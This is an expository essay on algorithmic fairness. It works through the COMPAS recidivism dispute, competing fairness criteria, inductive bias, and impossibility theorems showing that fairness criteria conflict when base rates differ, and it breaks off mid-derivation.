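# Whether bias in machine learning can be fully eliminated, and how principles of justice can guide its development

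## What bias means and what eliminating it would require

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such rules to predict who will repay a loan, employers to predict who will do well in a job, and courts to predict who will commit another crime. The predictions often come out differently for men and women, or for Black and white people. Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have written extensively about when such a difference is unfair and whether anyone can get rid of it. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace these questions to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that no test could meet them all.

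### Four senses of the word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bias". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias broadly, to include results that are prejudicial, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise "disparate". A system can have one of these faults without the others. Dignum and Bensch, in *Bias in Machine Learning*, surveyed how researchers use the term and found that definitions overlap, contradict each other or are missing.

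Statistical bias is consistent error in one direction, and it does not necessarily treat anyone unjustly. A scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased in this sense. So is an online survey about computer use, because the people who answer it are more interested in computers than the general public.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learning method needs to generalise from examples to new cases. Suppose a bank has records of a thousand past borrowers. Infinitely many formulas fit those records perfectly, but most of them only memorise the records and are useless for the next applicant. The method therefore has to favour some formulas over others, for instance by considering only those that add or subtract fixed multiples of income, debts and so on. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980. It is not in itself unfair, and Dignum and Bensch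 note that every method of learning from examples needs some. A method with too little inductive bias fits the noise in its data, while one with too much misses the pattern.

In everyday and legal use, bias means social prejudice, or judging people on preconceived notions instead of facts. The prejudice of people and institutions affects the records they keep, and a program that imitates those records can reproduce it even if none of the program's developers share it. In one data set that Dignum and Bensch describe, the label "cooking" appears disproportionately often alongside women, and models can learn this association.

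Most of the debate is about unfair bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats people that wrongs them because of the group they belong to. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that it makes sense to ask about an algorithm's motives, and takes "because of" to mean that group membership causes or explains the treatment. This reading covers a system with no record of anyone's race if race explains another trait, such as where a person lives, that drives the prediction. It excludes an interviewer who marks candidates down for poor eye contact when eye contact has nothing to do with their group, though that may well be unfair in a different way.

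Bias in one sense can cause bias in another, but it can also reduce it. A developer who deliberately collects extra examples from a small minority makes the data less representative of the population, and may get a fairer model as a result. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticises the literature for conflating statistical notions of bias with classification errors. The case that made the field famous is a dispute over which classification errors to count.

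### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that US courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It gives people a score from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the evidence behind a 2016 investigation in which that news organisation called the tool biased against Black defendants. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more, which the tool labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts for Black and white defendants were these:

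| | Low score, no new arrest | Higher score, no new arrest | Low score, new arrest | Higher score, new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 | 2,454 |

Nearly everything in the dispute follows from four rates:

- The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. Here 1,901 of 3,696 Black defendants had a new arrest (51%), and 966 of 2,454 white defendants (39%).
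- The false positive rate looks only at people without the outcome, and is the share of them whom the tool wrongly predicted to have it. That is 805 of 1,795 for Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 for white defendants (23%).
- The false negative rate looks only at people with the outcome, and is the share whom the tool wrongly predicted not to have it: 532 of 1,901 (28%) against 461 of 966 (48%).
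- The positive predictive value looks only at people whom the tool predicted to have the outcome, and is the share who did: 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) against 505 of 854 (59%).

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have received a low score.

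Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that the tool predicted about equally well for Black and white defendants, and that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. The criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar case from the same data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reported new arrests for 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% with medium scores, and 73% and 75% with high scores.

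Both sides' numbers could be right because they divided by different totals. ProPublica started from the people who had no new arrest and asked how many of them the tool had flagged. Northpointe started from the people with a given score and asked how many went on to a new arrest. ProPublica described the difference as one of perspective. A judge who sees a score wants to know how far to rely on it, while a defendant who will not be arrested again wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged. Later in 2016, computer scientists proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both demands, except in unusual cases.

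The two sides also disagreed over method. Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's reporters replied in *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the racial gap grows to threefold if only "high" scores count. Flores and colleagues' tables support this, with false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants at that cut-off. ProPublica's other main evidence was a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending. This evidence is weaker, and Flores and colleagues objected that the regression uses an arrest to predict a score that came before it.

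Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe noticed that some of the counts were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had correctly dropped people who had no new arrest and were scored too recently for two years of follow-up, but had kept 998 people who were scored just as recently and did have a new arrest. This is statistical bias in the plain sense. Without those 998, the base rates for Black and white defendants fall to 43% and 30%, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, and the false negative rates barely do, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. Northpointe's reply is slightly weaker, since the gap in positive predictive value widens from about four percentage points to about six.

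The outcome in every figure above is a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. Even Flores and colleagues, who found no racial bias in the tool, write that the difference in rearrest rates reflects the behaviour of the criminal justice system as well as that of defendants.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

A fairness criterion is a measurable condition, usually an equality between groups, that someone has proposed as a requirement or sign of fairness. Hedden lists eleven. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan proposed three criteria that represent most of the rest, and *The Fairness Field Guide* describes their scheme. Each criterion concerns the relationship between three quantities: a person's group G, the actual outcome Y (1 if it happens, 0 if it does not), and the prediction S. Often S is a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 giving the person's predicted probability of the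 outcome. The formulas here are for two groups, a and b, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

Independence holds when predictions are distributed alike in all groups:

P(S > t | G = a) = P(S > t | G = b), for every threshold t.

For yes-or-no decisions, this criterion is usually called demographic parity, and it requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. COMPAS falls far short of it, since it gave higher scores to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The criterion is most attractive where a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a loan. Hedden notes that many researchers still reject it, because even a perfect predictor would violate it when base rates differ between groups.

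Separation, also known as equalized odds, holds when predictions are distributed alike in all groups among people with the same actual outcome:

Under this condition, people with the same outcome Y are equally likely to have a score S above any threshold t, whether they belong to group a or group b:

P(S > t | Y = y, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = y, G = b), for every t, and for y = 0 and y = 1.

For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. ProPublica checked for this and found that the rates differed. The rationale is that people who behave the same way should, on balance, be treated the same way.

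Sufficiency holds when people with the same prediction have the outcome at the same rate in all groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every s.

Sufficiency requires a score to be equally good evidence whoever receives it. Calibration within groups is a stronger form, in which the score must also equal the probability of the outcome, so that in every group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so the stronger form does not strictly apply to them. The workshop paper *Reevaluating COMPAS* credits the tool with "weak calibration", which amounts to sufficiency. On ProPublica's counts, even sufficiency holds only roughly. There is a small gap in positive predictive value, and 65% of Black defendants with low scores had no new arrest, compared with 71% of white defendants with low scores.

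### Where bias enters

The lifecycle of a system runs from the decision to build it, through data, training, testing and use, to revision or withdrawal. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, identify seven sources of harm along the way. One example for each stage, most of them from Dignum and Bensch, gives an idea of the range:

- Deciding what to build. A lender cannot observe "creditworthiness", so someone has to invent a measure of it, and the choice of measure may put a group at a disadvantage before any data arrive.
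- Collecting data. An automated passport system in New Zealand rejected an Asian man's photograph on the ground that his eyes were closed. One possible reason is that its developers had trained it on too few pictures of Asian men.
- Training. Many programs attach a degree of certainty to each answer, and developers set a minimum. Fewer examples usually mean less certainty, so a loan applicant from a small minority may fall below the minimum even when the program's own answer is "approve".
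- Testing. ProPublica's file became perhaps the most widely used data set in the field, according to Barenstein, and anyone who tested a method on it without checking inherited the inflated base rates.
- Use. Flores and colleagues point out that Northpointe had developed the COMPAS recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases were over. Broward County applied them to people still awaiting trial.
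- Revision or withdrawal. Police make more arrests where there are more police. If a city keeps updating a crime-prediction system with its own arrest records, and sends officers where the system points, each round can reinforce the last.

Fixing bias at one stage may not fix it at the others. For example, developers can delete race from the training data, but the program may still infer much of that information from area codes.

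### What "fully eliminated" could mean

Hedden quotes several scholars who think bias cannot be eliminated. Their claims include "There is no such thing as an unbiased program" and "Race neutrality is not attainable". These claims may not deny the same thing, and people who say that bias can be eliminated may not be contradicting them, because "eliminating bias" could mean at least four things.

Eliminating bias could mean that no choice in a system's lifecycle reflects prejudice. Comparing error rates cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on people's reasons and the history behind their records. Error rates can differ even when the developer is not prejudiced, and prejudiced choices might happen to produce equal rates. Inductive bias would remain, since a learner cannot learn without assumptions. Whether that matters depends on whether those assumptions can be free of social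 content, which is disputed.

In a more mathematical sense, eliminating bias could mean that the system meets every fairness criterion exactly. This is much more demanding than meeting a single criterion, which a developer can often do. Hedden states the criteria in terms of expected rates rather than observed rates, because chance alone can make a system miss an equality in a particular batch of people.

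A weaker demand is that the system meet every criterion within a tolerance, which someone has to choose. Nobody in the COMPAS dispute named one in advance. Flores and colleagues called rearrest rates such as 29% and 35% "somewhat similar", and ProPublica described 59% and 63% as "roughly the same rate". Few people would describe 23% and 45% that way, but many real disparities fall in between.

Finally, it could mean that the system wrongs nobody. This is a moral claim, and a table of counts cannot establish it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates complaints that compare one person's treatment with another's from complaints that a person got less than they were due, regardless of how others were treated. A court that gave every defendant the same score would satisfy independence and separation, but it could still wrong someone it jailed because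 of that score. How seriously a system wrongs someone also depends on how its predictions are used. Judges have used COMPAS scores to help decide who goes to prison for longer and who goes into drug treatment instead. A defendant with a wrongly high score has a much more serious complaint if it leads to a longer prison sentence than if it leads to drug treatment.

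## The view that learning and judgement always carry bias

Some researchers think bias is impossible to eliminate because learning itself produces it. Curto and Comim (2023), in *SAF*, base this argument on the psychology of the people who build systems and create the data. Learning theorists point out that no program can generalise without assumptions, and several philosophers add that those assumptions involve values. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, offers theorems meant to show that unequal error is unavoidable even with good data and honest developers.

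### From categories to prejudice

Curto and Comim start from the work of the psychologist Gordon Allport. People learn by sorting things into categories and generalising from past experience. Sometimes they generalise too far and form a mistaken belief that makes them favour or dislike a whole group. Allport called this prejudice. He ranked the actions it can lead to, from speaking against a group to avoidance, discrimination, physical attack and extermination.

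Curto and Comim use "stereotype" to mean a prejudice that people in a culture share. People pass stereotypes on through the language they use about a group, which reinforces the prejudice. The effects show up in the data developers use, and developers also bring their own prejudices to the work. Because prejudice originates in how people interpret reality, Curto and Comim conclude that developers can manage bias but cannot remove it completely, and they propose a development process for managing it.

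Dignum (2021), in *The Myth of Complete AI-Fairness*, takes a similar view. People cannot think through every decision from scratch, so they rely on generalisations, and the data they produce will always reflect this. Attempts to correct the data also have limits. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a set of photographs of parliamentarians that was balanced by race and gender, but it was unbalanced in age, lighting and pose, and would be a poor basis for recognising children. Dignum does not treat all of this as a moral failing. She thinks the real problem is prejudice and discrimination.

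That distinction exposes a gap in Curto and Comim's argument. Everyone has to categorise, but prejudice in Allport's sense means generalising too far, and it does not follow that every generalisation goes too far. Curto and Comim themselves say that people can question their prejudices through knowledge and empathy. Their argument gives good reason to expect some prejudice in any large group of people, but it does not show that any particular prejudice is inevitable or that a small group must have any. They also do not measure how much prejudice remains after a careful team has looked for it.

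A product can also be biased without any prejudice on the part of its makers. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order by surname in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. In US census data, Stinson found that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

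Stinson concludes that knowing a programmer's intentions were pure is little help in judging whether the model is biased. Knowing that a programmer is prejudiced seems to be little help either. Someone with a low opinion of women can write a program that reads postcodes off envelopes, and that opinion has no obvious way to affect the result. *Bias in Machine Learning*, a survey of the technical literature by Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, similarly reports that bias in the process of building a model may or may not make the model itself biased. Prejudice in the makers therefore raises the risk of an unfair product but does not guarantee one, and removing it would not ensure that the product is fair.

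### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

Learning theory supplies a stricter sense in which bias is unavoidable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. The two kinds left are both hot and bright, and one of them smells. Four rules fit the six known bowls perfectly:

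| Rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, smelly |
|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | Not tasty | Not tasty |
| Only hot, bright, smelly bowls are tasty | Not tasty | Tasty |
| Only hot, bright bowls with no smell are tasty | Tasty | Not tasty |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty, and no others | Tasty | Tasty |

The examples fit each of these rules equally well. Most people would probably choose the first because it is simplest, but their preference for simple rules is an assumption they bring to the data. This is the inductive bias that Mitchell described in 1980.

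The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer developed in the 1990s, generalise the example. Whatever a program predicts for the last two bowls, it will be right about both under one of the four rules, right about only one bowl under two of them, and wrong about both under the fourth. If all four rules are equally likely, its average error is one half, the same as guessing. The same holds for every program and every incomplete set of examples when the error is averaged over all the ways the world could be. Wolpert interpreted this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

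Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that interpretation because it depends on giving every possible world the same weight. This amounts to assuming that a coin toss settles whether each kind of bowl is tasty. The first six bowls would then carry no information about the others, so the interpretation in effect assumes that learning is impossible. The theorems do establish the more modest point that no method can learn from data alone in every possible world. Every method has to favour some worlds over others.

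In many standard methods, the developer chooses the bias explicitly. The developer supplies data and a class of candidate rules, and the program picks the rule in that class that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the class is not too complex and there are enough examples, theory guarantees that the chosen rule will probably be nearly as good as the best one in the class. This does not guarantee that the class contains a good rule, and a developer who doubts that it does can choose a different class.

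A learner can have built-in assumptions without being unfair. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* gives the example of an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. The network had strong assumptions built in, such as that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. These assumptions are about shapes and wrong nobody. The network's developers reported errors on styles of handwriting missing from their training data. If those styles were more common in one community, its members might get worse service, but the cause would be the gap in the data, not the assumptions about shapes.

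Inductive bias can still contribute to unfair bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines an admissions program that learns which past students went on to successful careers in mathematics. It compares each applicant with those students, who are mostly men, and rejects a woman named Mary. The assumption that similar people have similar outcomes seems harmless, but it becomes harmful when the examples are skewed and the measure of similarity gives weight to traits associated with gender. Groups with few examples are especially at risk, because predictions about their members depend more on assumptions.

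Johnson defines bias by its function, as whatever guides a choice between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well, so that "bias exists anywhere induction does". Human vision is biased in this sense because it assumes that light comes from above, which is usually true. She says that this definition is morally neutral and that separating good biases from bad ones requires a further theory. The philosopher Thomas Kelly instead defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. All learning is biased in Johnson's sense, but this does not imply that it is flawed. The no-free-lunch theorems do not support the further criticism that all learning is biased in Kelly's sense.

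### Values in the choices that data leave open

If data cannot determine the rule, something else has to, and some philosophers argue that this always includes social or ethical values. The argument is easiest to accept for decisions made before training. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch use the term "specification bias" for choices about what a system takes in and what it predicts. Whoever built Mary's admissions program had to choose whether to predict who will have "a successful career in mathematics", who will pass the course, who will benefit most from it, or something else. The university also has to decide what counts as success when labelling past students, and which facts about applicants to use. These choices depend partly on what the university thinks admission is for, which no data set can settle.

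In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson assumes everyone accepts that values play a role in choosing which problems to work on. She asks whether the inference itself could be free of values, even for a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests, and gives two main reasons for thinking it could not.

One of Johnson's arguments is that nobody can cleanly separate values that aim only at truth, such as simplicity, from social ones. Her example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes, and twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson argues that the preference for a simple theory brought in the social assumption that the male body is the standard one.

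Johnson's other reason is the risk of error. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. A program that detects people with 75% accuracy could be acceptable for switching on office lights, but not for steering a car. Johnson sees the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about how harmful it is to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk.

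A program that reports only a probability and leaves the decision to a person may still make such judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim that could be wrong. Johnson adds that risk scores have been found to sway judges' rulings. A developer must also choose a loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each kind of error counts during training.

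Dotan, in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems, arguing that accuracy alone cannot select a theory and that other values are also needed. Sterkenburg, the main critic of both arguments, has shifted position somewhat. In *Values in machine learning* (2024), Sterkenburg argued that the general argument from the limits of data does not show that algorithms are value-laden. In a revision dated December 2025, Sterkenburg still calls some of the arguments too quick but accepts that values of some kind always enter in practice.

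Sterkenburg objects that a gap in the evidence does not have to be filled with social values. A developer may choose an assumption, such as one about the shapes of digits, because it seems true. If the problem is that no assumption has an ultimate justification, social values cannot supply one either. The Ambien case fits this reading at least as well as Johnson's. The assumption that men and women process the drug alike was false, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to check it. Sterkenburg concedes that real design also involves choices that evidence does not force, such as using a loss function because it is convenient to compute. He leaves open whether such practical considerations count among the ethical and social values that Johnson has in mind.

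Johnson's argument from the risk of error seems stronger than her argument about simplicity, at least for systems that inform serious decisions. But even if it succeeds, it shows only that developers have no neutral option. A hospital that counts a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm has made a value judgement, but may have wronged nobody by doing so. In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, Nyrup (2022) argues that explaining such judgements after the fact works well for how developers formulated the problem, but not for other sources of values. One is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

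### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than's theorems concern unequal error directly, and use a single measure of it, so they do not rely on conflicts between fairness criteria. Let C(h) be the average cost of a decision rule h, for instance its error rate. Pick out a group that makes up a share p of the population, and let C_b(h) be the average cost within that group and C_r(h) the average cost among the rest. Than measures disparity by the ratio

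ε = C_r(h) / C_b(h).

A ratio of 1 means equality, and a ratio below 1 means that the group does worse than everyone else.

The first theorem is about uncertainty that no rule can remove. Let h* be the most accurate rule possible given the available information, and suppose that even h* makes some errors in the group. Then for every rule h:

- C(h) ≥ ε · C_b(h*) if ε is at most 1;
- C(h) ≥ (1 − p) · ε · C_b(h*) if ε is greater than 1.

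The proof starts from the overall cost, p · C_b(h) + (1 − p) · C_r(h). Since C_r(h) = ε · C_b(h), this equals [p + (1 − p)ε] · C_b(h). The factor in brackets is at least ε in the first case and at least (1 − p)ε in the second. No rule can do better in the group than h*.

Suppose the group is 20% of the population, and the best possible error rates are 10% in the group and 2% among the rest. The most accurate rule is wrong 3.6% of the time overall, and the ratio of the lower error rate to the higher is 0.2. At a ratio of 1, the theorem requires an overall error of at least 10%. Because the group's error cannot fall below 10%, equalizing the two rates means making predictions worse for everyone else.

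Than's summary of the theorem, that any rule is "either bad or unfair", is too strong. Equal error rates remain possible, and the accuracy lost in achieving them depends on how much harder one group is to predict than the other. If the best possible error were 10% in both groups, the most accurate rule would already have equal error rates. The limit also depends on the information available, so better information about the group could lower it.

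The second theorem covers tasks where some rule makes no errors for anyone, and the learner must find it from n examples. To avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, Than replaces C_b in the ratio with a floor c whenever C_b is below c. The theorem states that for any learner there is a task of this kind on which the average ratio is at least 1/4.

To prove it, Than gives everyone in the group the same label, divides the rest of the population into at least 2n equal cells, and tosses a coin to label each cell. The examples fall in at most n cells, so at least half the cells remain unseen. In those cells the learner can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time on average. Its expected error outside the group is therefore at least 1/4, so the ratio is also at least 1/4.

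Than overstates what this establishes. Equality means a ratio of 1, which a lower bound of 1/4 does not exclude. A program that ignores the data and tosses a coin is useless, but it is perfectly equal, with an error rate of one half in both groups on every task. The construction does cause trouble for a learner that makes no errors in the group. With a floor of 0.01, its average ratio would be at least 25. So no learner can be guaranteed to be both accurate and equal on every conceivable task.

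Than attributes the disparity to small groups being hard to learn about, but the proof does not depend on this. In the proof, the rest of the population is harder to learn about than the group, and the bound is the same whatever the group's size. Learning about small groups is often a real problem, though, since a group that makes up 2% of the population will supply only about 20 of every 1,000 randomly chosen examples.

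Than also derives a worst-case overall error of at least (1 − p)c/4 and infers that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples. This does not follow, because the floor c is part of the measure of disparity and does not affect how many errors a learner makes. The proof already implies a worst-case error of at least (1 − p)/4, whatever the floor and whether or not fairness is required. This is close to the ordinary no-free-lunch result.

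We can infer little about an actual task from worst-case bounds of this kind. Than's hard task consists of coin tosses, and the number of cells grows with the number of examples. If the task stayed fixed, more examples would eventually cover it. Most real tasks also have patterns that carry over from one case to similar ones, which is why machine learning works. Than acknowledges that the severity of these effects in specific applications is an open empirical question.

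The third theorem is about limited models. Its formula is the same as the first theorem's, except that C_b(h*) is replaced by the lowest cost in the group that any rule in the developer's chosen class can achieve. For example, a hospital might flag every patient whose blood test is above some cut-off. For most patients only high readings are dangerous, but in one group low readings are dangerous too. No single cut-off will work for that group, however much data the hospital collects. This is a clear way for inductive bias to produce unequal error, and it is also the easiest to fix, because the hospital can allow rules with two cut-offs. But more flexible rules usually need more examples, so fixing the model can make the shortage of data worse.

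### When unequal error is unfair

The "group" in Than's theorems can be any part of the population, including the people whose outcomes are hard to predict. A system naturally makes more errors on these hard cases. This need not produce a gap between men and women, or between Black and white people, if they are equally common among the hard cases. Whether some social groups are harder to predict than others depends on the task and cannot be determined from the theorems.

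Equal error rates may not be what fairness requires. Suppose a system has an error rate of 2% for 80% of the population and 10% for the other 20%. Raising the lower rate to match the higher one would mean more mistakes for the larger group and no benefit to the smaller one. Some people might accept this if, for example, the system distributes something the groups compete for, but it would be much harder to defend in medical diagnosis. Dignum recalls that pupils at her children's school wanted to share cookies equally but readily accepted that a classmate with dyslexia should get extra time in an exam.

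How strong a complaint people have about unequal errors depends largely on why the errors occur and whether someone could have prevented them. Stinson cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that facial analysis programs were about ten times less accurate at determining gender for Black women than for white men. Researchers attribute the gap to a lack of Black and female faces in the training data. Developers could have collected more, so the people the programs misclassified have a strong complaint. The complaint would be weaker if a disease produced fainter symptoms in one group and doctors had already tried every available test. Than also warns against reading the theorems as a reason to give up, and recommends collecting more informative features, adding examples from poorly covered groups, and using models that can represent those groups' patterns.

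## The view that fairness criteria cannot all be met at once

Another argument that bias is unavoidable applies to any set of predictions, regardless of how the person or machine making them learned to do so. When base rates differ between groups, it is arithmetically impossible for the predictions to satisfy several fairness criteria at once, except in a few special cases.

### The test-fairness debates

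The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by most employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests these institutions used were discriminatory. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions of a fair test that researchers proposed over the next decade.

Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias. Suppose a college uses one line on a graph to predict every student's grades from their test scores. Cleary called the test biased for a group if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for its members. Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how a college uses the scores. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group.

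Darlington showed in the same year that these definitions conflict. He restated each one as the correlation it requires between group membership and test score. Suppose group membership correlates at 0.2 with later performance, and the test correlates at 0.5 with performance. Then Cleary's definition requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, which resembles separation, requires 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5), and a fourth, which resembles independence, requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are uncorrelated.

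By 1976, Petersen and Novick had described criteria equivalent to separation and sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions. Research on such definitions then largely stopped, partly, Hutchinson and Mitchell think, because nobody could say when to prefer one definition over another. Institutions still had to choose, and in 1981 the US employment service began ranking job applicants against others of the same ethnic group, which gives every group the same distribution of ranks. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

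### Base rates and error rates

The COMPAS dispute revived the subject. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found a short equation that connects the rates the two sides had quoted. For a group of N people with base rate p, it relates the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

1. In this group, Np people have the outcome. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which is Np(1 − FNR) people.
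2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds of the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, this factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too.

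Suppose there are two groups of 400 people, with base rates of 50% and 25%. A tool has a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 25% in both. The last row shows what happens if someone raises the second group's false positive rate to match the first group's:

| | Have the outcome | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% | 75% |
| Second group | 100 | 75 | 25 | 8.3% | 75% |
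| Second group, FPR raised | 100 | 75 | 75 | 25% | 50% |

A flag is now less likely to be correct for the second group than for the first, and the tool wrongly flags 50 more people. If the first group's false positive rate is instead lowered to 8.3% and its PPV stays at 75%, the equation requires an FNR of 75%. The tool would then find only 50 of the 200 people with the outcome, instead of 150.

Chouldechova describes the same choice for COMPAS. A developer can let the false negative rates, the false positive rates, or the predictive values differ between Black and white defendants. Matching the false positive rates and setting the positive predictive value for Black defendants to the 59% found for white defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. She suggests that letting the predictive values differ may be better, at least in some cases.

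The choice can affect how long people spend in jail. If judges jailed everyone with a higher score for an extra year, the average difference in jail time between Black and white defendants with no new arrest would be a year multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. On ProPublica's counts, the Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average.

In the equation, the difference in base rates accounts for only part of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. On ProPublica's counts, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would therefore have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants among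 those who were arrested again. The base rates did not make that difference unavoidable.

The base rates may also be misleading. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, arrest rates could differ between groups that offend at the same rate.

Tools that never flag anyone wrongly are an exception. Suppose a medical test detects half of all cases in both groups and never flags a healthy person. Its PPV is 100%, its FPR is zero and its FNR is 50% in both groups, whatever their base rates. The test still violates sufficiency, because people who test negative are more likely to have the disease in one group than in the other. With the base rates above, 33% of people who test negative in the first group have the disease, compared with 14% in the second.

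### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

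The last two conditions together are a weaker version of separation because they compare only averages. The theorem is that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. Calibration means that if 10 people have a score of 0.7, then 7 of them are expected to have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 7. Adding up over all scores, the total of a group's scores equals the number of its members who have the outcome. Let y be the average score among people with the outcome, and x the average among people without it. In a group with base rate p, the average score is then

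p · y + (1 − p) · x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Here too, x depends on the odds of the outcome, because it equals those odds times 1 − y. With a base rate of 50%, x equals 1 − y. With a base rate of 25%, it equals a third of that. If people with the outcome have an average score (y) of 0.7 in both groups, people without it must have an average score (x) of 0.3 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Both equations hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

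If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. A developer could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone a score equal to the base rate, but that score would not distinguish between people. A more informative score might still fail to meet all three conditions.

The theorem assumes that the developer knows the exact rate of the outcome for every combination of recorded facts. Collecting more examples of the same kind therefore cannot remove the conflict, although recording more informative facts could reduce it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must nearly fit one of the two exceptions. They do not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

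### Why each pair of criteria conflicts

The same conflict arises between any two of independence, separation and sufficiency. Smola and Smola give a short proof for each pair, again assuming that base rates differ.

Sufficiency and independence can never both hold when two groups have different base rates. Under sufficiency, people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in both groups. If we replace each person's score with that rate, the average in each group equals the group's base rate. Under independence, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so these averages, and therefore the base rates, must be equal.

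For independence and separation, consider yes-or-no predictions. The share of a group that a tool flags is

p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR.

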